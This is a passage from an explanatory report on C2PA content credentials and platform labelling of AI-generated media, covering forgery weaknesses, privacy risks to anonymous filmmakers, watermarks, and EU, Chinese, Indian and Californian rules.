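Platforms can also use credentials to mark what came from a camera. Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, told Goldman in 2024 that this was closer to the credentials' original purpose. He saw Content Credentials as a tool for people who want to prove that their work is authentic, and didn't expect them to identify all AI content.

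YouTube introduced a "Captured with a camera" notice in October 2024. To qualify, a video must be recorded with a device or app that supports version 2.1 or later of the C2PA standard, and its C2PA record must stay intact until upload. Edits that significantly change the picture or sound disqualify the video. The notice appears in the expanded description. YouTube has since moved its main AI labels out of that section because few people look there.

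Instagram now has a label for content it has verified as camera-captured, with minor edits allowed, according to AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI-generated images and videos* (2026), an automated news summary. Signed camera manifests are the obvious way to verify this, but AiSeek doesn't describe Instagram's method.

The upload tests of 2025 and 2026 used AI-made files, so they don't measure how often either notice appears. YouTube's conditions suggest that its notice is rare. Mantzarlis found that saving an AI video can strip its metadata. If the same happens to signed camera footage, a photographer could lose the notice without editing anything.

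## Whether better platforms would be enough

Even if every platform read each credential it received, kept it attached and let users open it, many AI files would still arrive without one. Some of the credentials that did arrive would mislead viewers or expose the people who made the files.

### Files that never had a mark

The hardest gap to close is the one left by open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computer. Santos and Castellanos (2026) argue in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect* that nobody can enforce a duty to mark AI content once a model's weights are public. Both work for WITNESS, a human rights group that trains people to document abuses on video. According to WITNESS (2026), open-weight models are often the source of some of the most harmful AI content.

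Some commercial generators don't mark their output either. *Content Authentication & Provenance*, a wiki page from the EA Crux Project, reports that only 38% of AI image generators add watermarks. The share of AI images with watermarks could be quite different, because a few popular tools probably make much of what people post.

C2PA's supporters mostly accept this limit. C2PA warns that its standard doesn't protect against the complete removal of a manifest. In *Where are you from*, Paquin (2025) acknowledges that malicious generators may leave credentials out. But Paquin, who co-wrote Microsoft's report with Young and colleagues, thinks it is more important to know where a file came from, who made it and how it has changed than to know whether it is "AI or not".

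Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, makes a similar case for Truepic. He concedes that authentication is "not a silver bullet", but says that building it into a camera makes it possible to verify a picture's origin and whether anyone has altered it. This helps a photographer who wants to be believed, but does little for someone watching an unmarked AI video, which is the case the platforms' AI labels are meant to handle.

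### What perfect platforms would gain

A rough calculation shows how much depends on platforms. Let $m$ be the share of AI posts marked at creation, $u$ the share of those still marked at upload, and $p$ the share of marked uploads that the platform labels. The share of all AI posts that get a label because of a mark is then

$$L = m \times u \times p$$

Nobody has measured $m$ or $u$, so the numbers here are illustrative. If $m = 0.5$ and $u = 0.6$, generators mark 500 out of 1,000 AI posts, and 300 of those still have their mark when they reach the platform.

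The upload tests suggest two values for $p$, about three quarters (the September 2026 rate for uploads with a readable credential) and one third (TikTok's rate in March).

| Posts labelled, out of 1,000 | Platform labels three quarters of marked uploads | Platform labels one third |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 225 | 100 |
| Perfect platform ($p = 1$) | 300 | 300 |
| Universal marking ($m = 1$) | 450 | 200 |
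| Both | 600 | 600 |

Fixing one step completely divides the total number of labels by the share of posts that currently get through that step, so fixing the step with the lowest share adds the most labels. At the September rate, marking every AI post adds 225 labels, while having the platform label every marked post adds 75. At the March rate, fixing the platform adds more. If half of AI posts are unmarked, platforms that have already improved their labelling have less to gain from improving it further.

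Even with both fixes, 400 posts go unlabelled because they lose their mark before upload. Some of those losses happen on other platforms, when people download a post and share it elsewhere, so better preservation would also raise $u$. The calculation leaves out labels from uploaders or AI detectors. It also assumes that newly marked files would keep their marks as often as the rest, which is optimistic if the people now choosing unmarked generators want to deceive.

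The Washington Post found the credential preserved on none of its eight posts. If a platform preserves no credentials, universal marking doesn't help. So the third view is a much better argument about labels than about the credential itself.

### Genuine credentials that mislead

An accurate credential can still give the wrong impression. In one scenario from Young and colleagues, an attacker deliberately recreates the problem from the Photoshop dispute by using an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The tool correctly signs a statement that AI modified the image. If a platform reduces that statement to an AI label, it helps the attacker discredit the photograph.

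Their remedy is to also show viewers a thumbnail of the original and the region that changed, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters. A platform that discards the manifest can't show either, so better platforms would help here.

It is harder to deal with an attacker who gives an AI image a forged credential identifying it as a camera photo. A platform that preserves all credentials will preserve the forged one too, and displaying credentials more often doesn't help if the software accepts the signer as trusted.

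In an April 2026 analysis, Golaszewski and colleagues show that such forgeries are a practical problem. C2PA's two security claims are that software can detect tampering with a credential and that it can detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range. They conclude that the standard achieves neither. One reason is that validators don't have to check whether a signer's certificate has been revoked, as it should be if the signer's key is compromised.

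In one example, Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither showed the user that the certificate had been revoked.

They found other weaknesses:

- The signed data contains no reference to the trusted timestamp, so someone can replace the timestamp without breaking the signature.
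- Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS location in the exclusion range. The researchers changed the location in a photo, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning.
- An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

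Two of these weaknesses come from attempts to protect privacy. C2PA made revocation checks optional for that reason, and the exclusion range lets people redact a location after taking a picture. Golaszewski and colleagues think other designs would protect privacy better while giving up less security. For example, they would let validators use published lists of revoked certificates, which the standard forbids.

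These flaws matter more for camera notices than for AI labels, because someone passing off an AI video as real has no use for a forged credential that says "AI". But a notice like YouTube's "Captured with a camera" depends on the kind of signature that the Nikon case undermined. Replaced timestamps are most serious for journalists and courts, who often need to know when someone took a picture.

Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the C2PA standard and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They still consider C2PA a promising idea, but not ready for journalism or legal evidence.

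Views also differ on C2PA's conformance programme, which certifies products. Young and colleagues regard it as a foundation for trust and note that it now assigns security levels to signing certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines the source code. Young and colleagues' report is from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, so their confidence isn't independent. But they also concede that conventional offline cameras can't support high-confidence results without secure hardware.

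### Credentials that reveal too much

Privacy critics worry instead that preserving credentials could expose people who need to stay anonymous. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (2026), which Masnick (2026) quotes at length on Techdirt, describes a documentary filmmaker who gives her name when she installs an editing program. By default, the program adds her account details to the credential of every file she exports. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising, and sends the clip to a press freedom group. She means to do so anonymously, but the clip's credential includes her name.

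A platform that kept the full manifest and let anyone open it would have exposed her, while stripping the manifest would have protected her. Better preservation therefore carries a risk that the upload tests don't measure, and platforms would need to decide which fields to keep.

The risk remains even if a file doesn't name the photographer. WITNESS also describes how a state could map a photographer's movements by collecting the locations, times and device identifiers in their published work, even if no single file contained anything very sensitive.

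*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 review by the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, raises a related problem with consent, since distrust of files without credentials pressures people to opt in. Goldman (2025), in *Big Tech’s standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line*, reports the group's concern that small outlets and independent journalists could be at a disadvantage if they aren't on the lists of trusted signers.

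Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) also argue in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that the system becomes less voluntary as it becomes more useful. Because people can remove credentials, a missing one would have to count as suspicious to deter removal. That only works if nearly everything has a credential, including real footage.

C2PA acknowledges the danger. In its own assessment of possible harms, which the World Privacy Forum quotes, it says that C2PA-enabled tools "may result in human rights violations". C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* lists governments' use of manifest repositories to track content among the risks. C2PA responds that the specifications are opt-in and include features that can keep personal information confidential. That is true of the standard, but the filmmaker's program could comply with it and still expose her through a default setting.

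*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes better designs that let people sign under a pseudonym or anonymously. For example, a photographer could prove that they work for a news agency, and not even the agency could tell which photographer signed.

WITNESS doesn't oppose credentials. *Trustworthy by Design*, from WITNESS, quotes Jacobo Castellanos at the launch of the group's report calling provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust". The privacy objection is weakest for fully AI-generated files, since their manifests can name the generator and leave out the user. A platform could start by preserving those manifests.

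### Ways around the platform

If platforms keep removing manifests, generators can add a marker that survives uploading. In May 2026, OpenAI began combining its Content Credentials with an invisible watermark. Young and colleagues rate watermarks as resistant to removal by platforms but not to deliberate attacks. The September upload test is consistent with their rating for platforms.

A watermark with an identifier can be used to find the whole stored manifest, but one that only shows that a certain company's AI made the file gives a viewer no information about later edits.

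Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, and only 20 gave high confidence. In all 20, either the file contained a valid manifest or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. Re-encoding on social media rules out such a match, so even a fully recovered record is a low-confidence result by Microsoft's standard, and tools should either withhold it from the general public or clearly mark it as less certain.

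That standard seems too strict for a simple AI label. If a robust watermark indicates that a generator made a video, re-encoding the video doesn't make that less likely. The standard makes more sense for edited photographs, where a watermark from a tiny AI edit could make a real picture look synthetic.

Google's checks in Gemini, Search and Chrome let viewers look for marks themselves instead of relying on the platform to show them. Once the manifest is gone, a check that reads manifests finds nothing. A check for Google's SynthID watermark can still identify output from generators that use it, but it doesn't restore the signed record.

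The larger limit is probably the effort that checking takes. Viewers rarely click on Instagram's AI label, so few are likely to run a separate check on a video in their feed. WITNESS also warns that checking can leave a record of what someone viewed, so checking tools need privacy protections.

Watermarks may be more useful for estimating how much AI content a platform carries than for judging individual posts. Susser and colleagues compare them to wastewater testing, which tracks a disease through a community without diagnosing each person. A platform could make this estimate even if some individual results are wrong. Meta's label statistics lack such a figure, though the estimate would miss content from generators that add no watermark.

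### What the law asks of platforms

Voluntary adoption has left platforms free to skip preservation. New laws change that in some places, but most of them concern marking or labelling.

| Law | What platforms must do | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Nothing, if they only distribute other people's content | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Check files' metadata for AI marks and notify viewers | In force since September 2025 |
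| India's 2026 rules | Ask uploaders about AI use, verify their answers and label AI content | In force since February 2026 |
| California's AB 853 | Detect, retain and disclose provenance data, and let users inspect it | Platform duties begin in January 2027 |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers, who supply AI systems, to mark synthetic output as AI-made in a machine-readable format, and deployers, who use the systems, to disclose deepfakes. According to the law firm Covington, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 said that platforms which merely pass on other people's content are not deployers, and only encouraged them to preserve marks. A platform that runs its own AI generator is still a provider of that generator, so Meta and Google have duties for their AI tools even if they have none for their feeds.

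Generators already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). This should raise $m$, the share of files marked at creation. But the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the law requires only a mark indicating that AI made the content, and merely encourages a fuller provenance record. WITNESS considers this the Code's main failing. Marking is also optional for open-weight models.

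Santos and Castellanos add that the exemption for personal, non-professional use covers many viral deepfakes and shifts the burden "downstream onto platforms". But Article 50 doesn't bind platforms that only distribute content, so the burden may fall on no one. The EU's Digital Services Act does require companies to reduce systemic risks such as deceptive content, and Young and colleagues note that the Commission named provenance as a key measure in its election guidance. That gives platforms a reason to act but is much less specific than a duty to keep manifests.

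China and India place duties on platforms. Young and colleagues describe earlier Chinese rules on synthetic media that also forbid organisations and individuals from deleting or concealing AI labels. In both countries, though, viewers mainly get a notice on the post rather than a credential they can open.

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended by AB 853, comes closest to requiring all four acts. Large platforms will have to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when it reliably shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content, and let users inspect the data. They will also have to retain the data "to the extent technically feasible".

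Young and colleagues support preservation but worry that the law's wording could lead platforms to display unsigned metadata next to signed credentials as if both were equally reliable. They also say it isn't technically possible for generators to meet the law's requirement that marks be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove."

Enforcement is mostly untested. Breaches of the EU's marking rules can bring fines of up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but in August Santos and Castellanos still called enforcement an open question. California has no requirements to enforce against platforms until January. The first disputes there may well concern what is "technically feasible". TikTok already writes C2PA data into files that users download, so other large platforms will find it hard to argue that re-encoding makes a signed record impossible.
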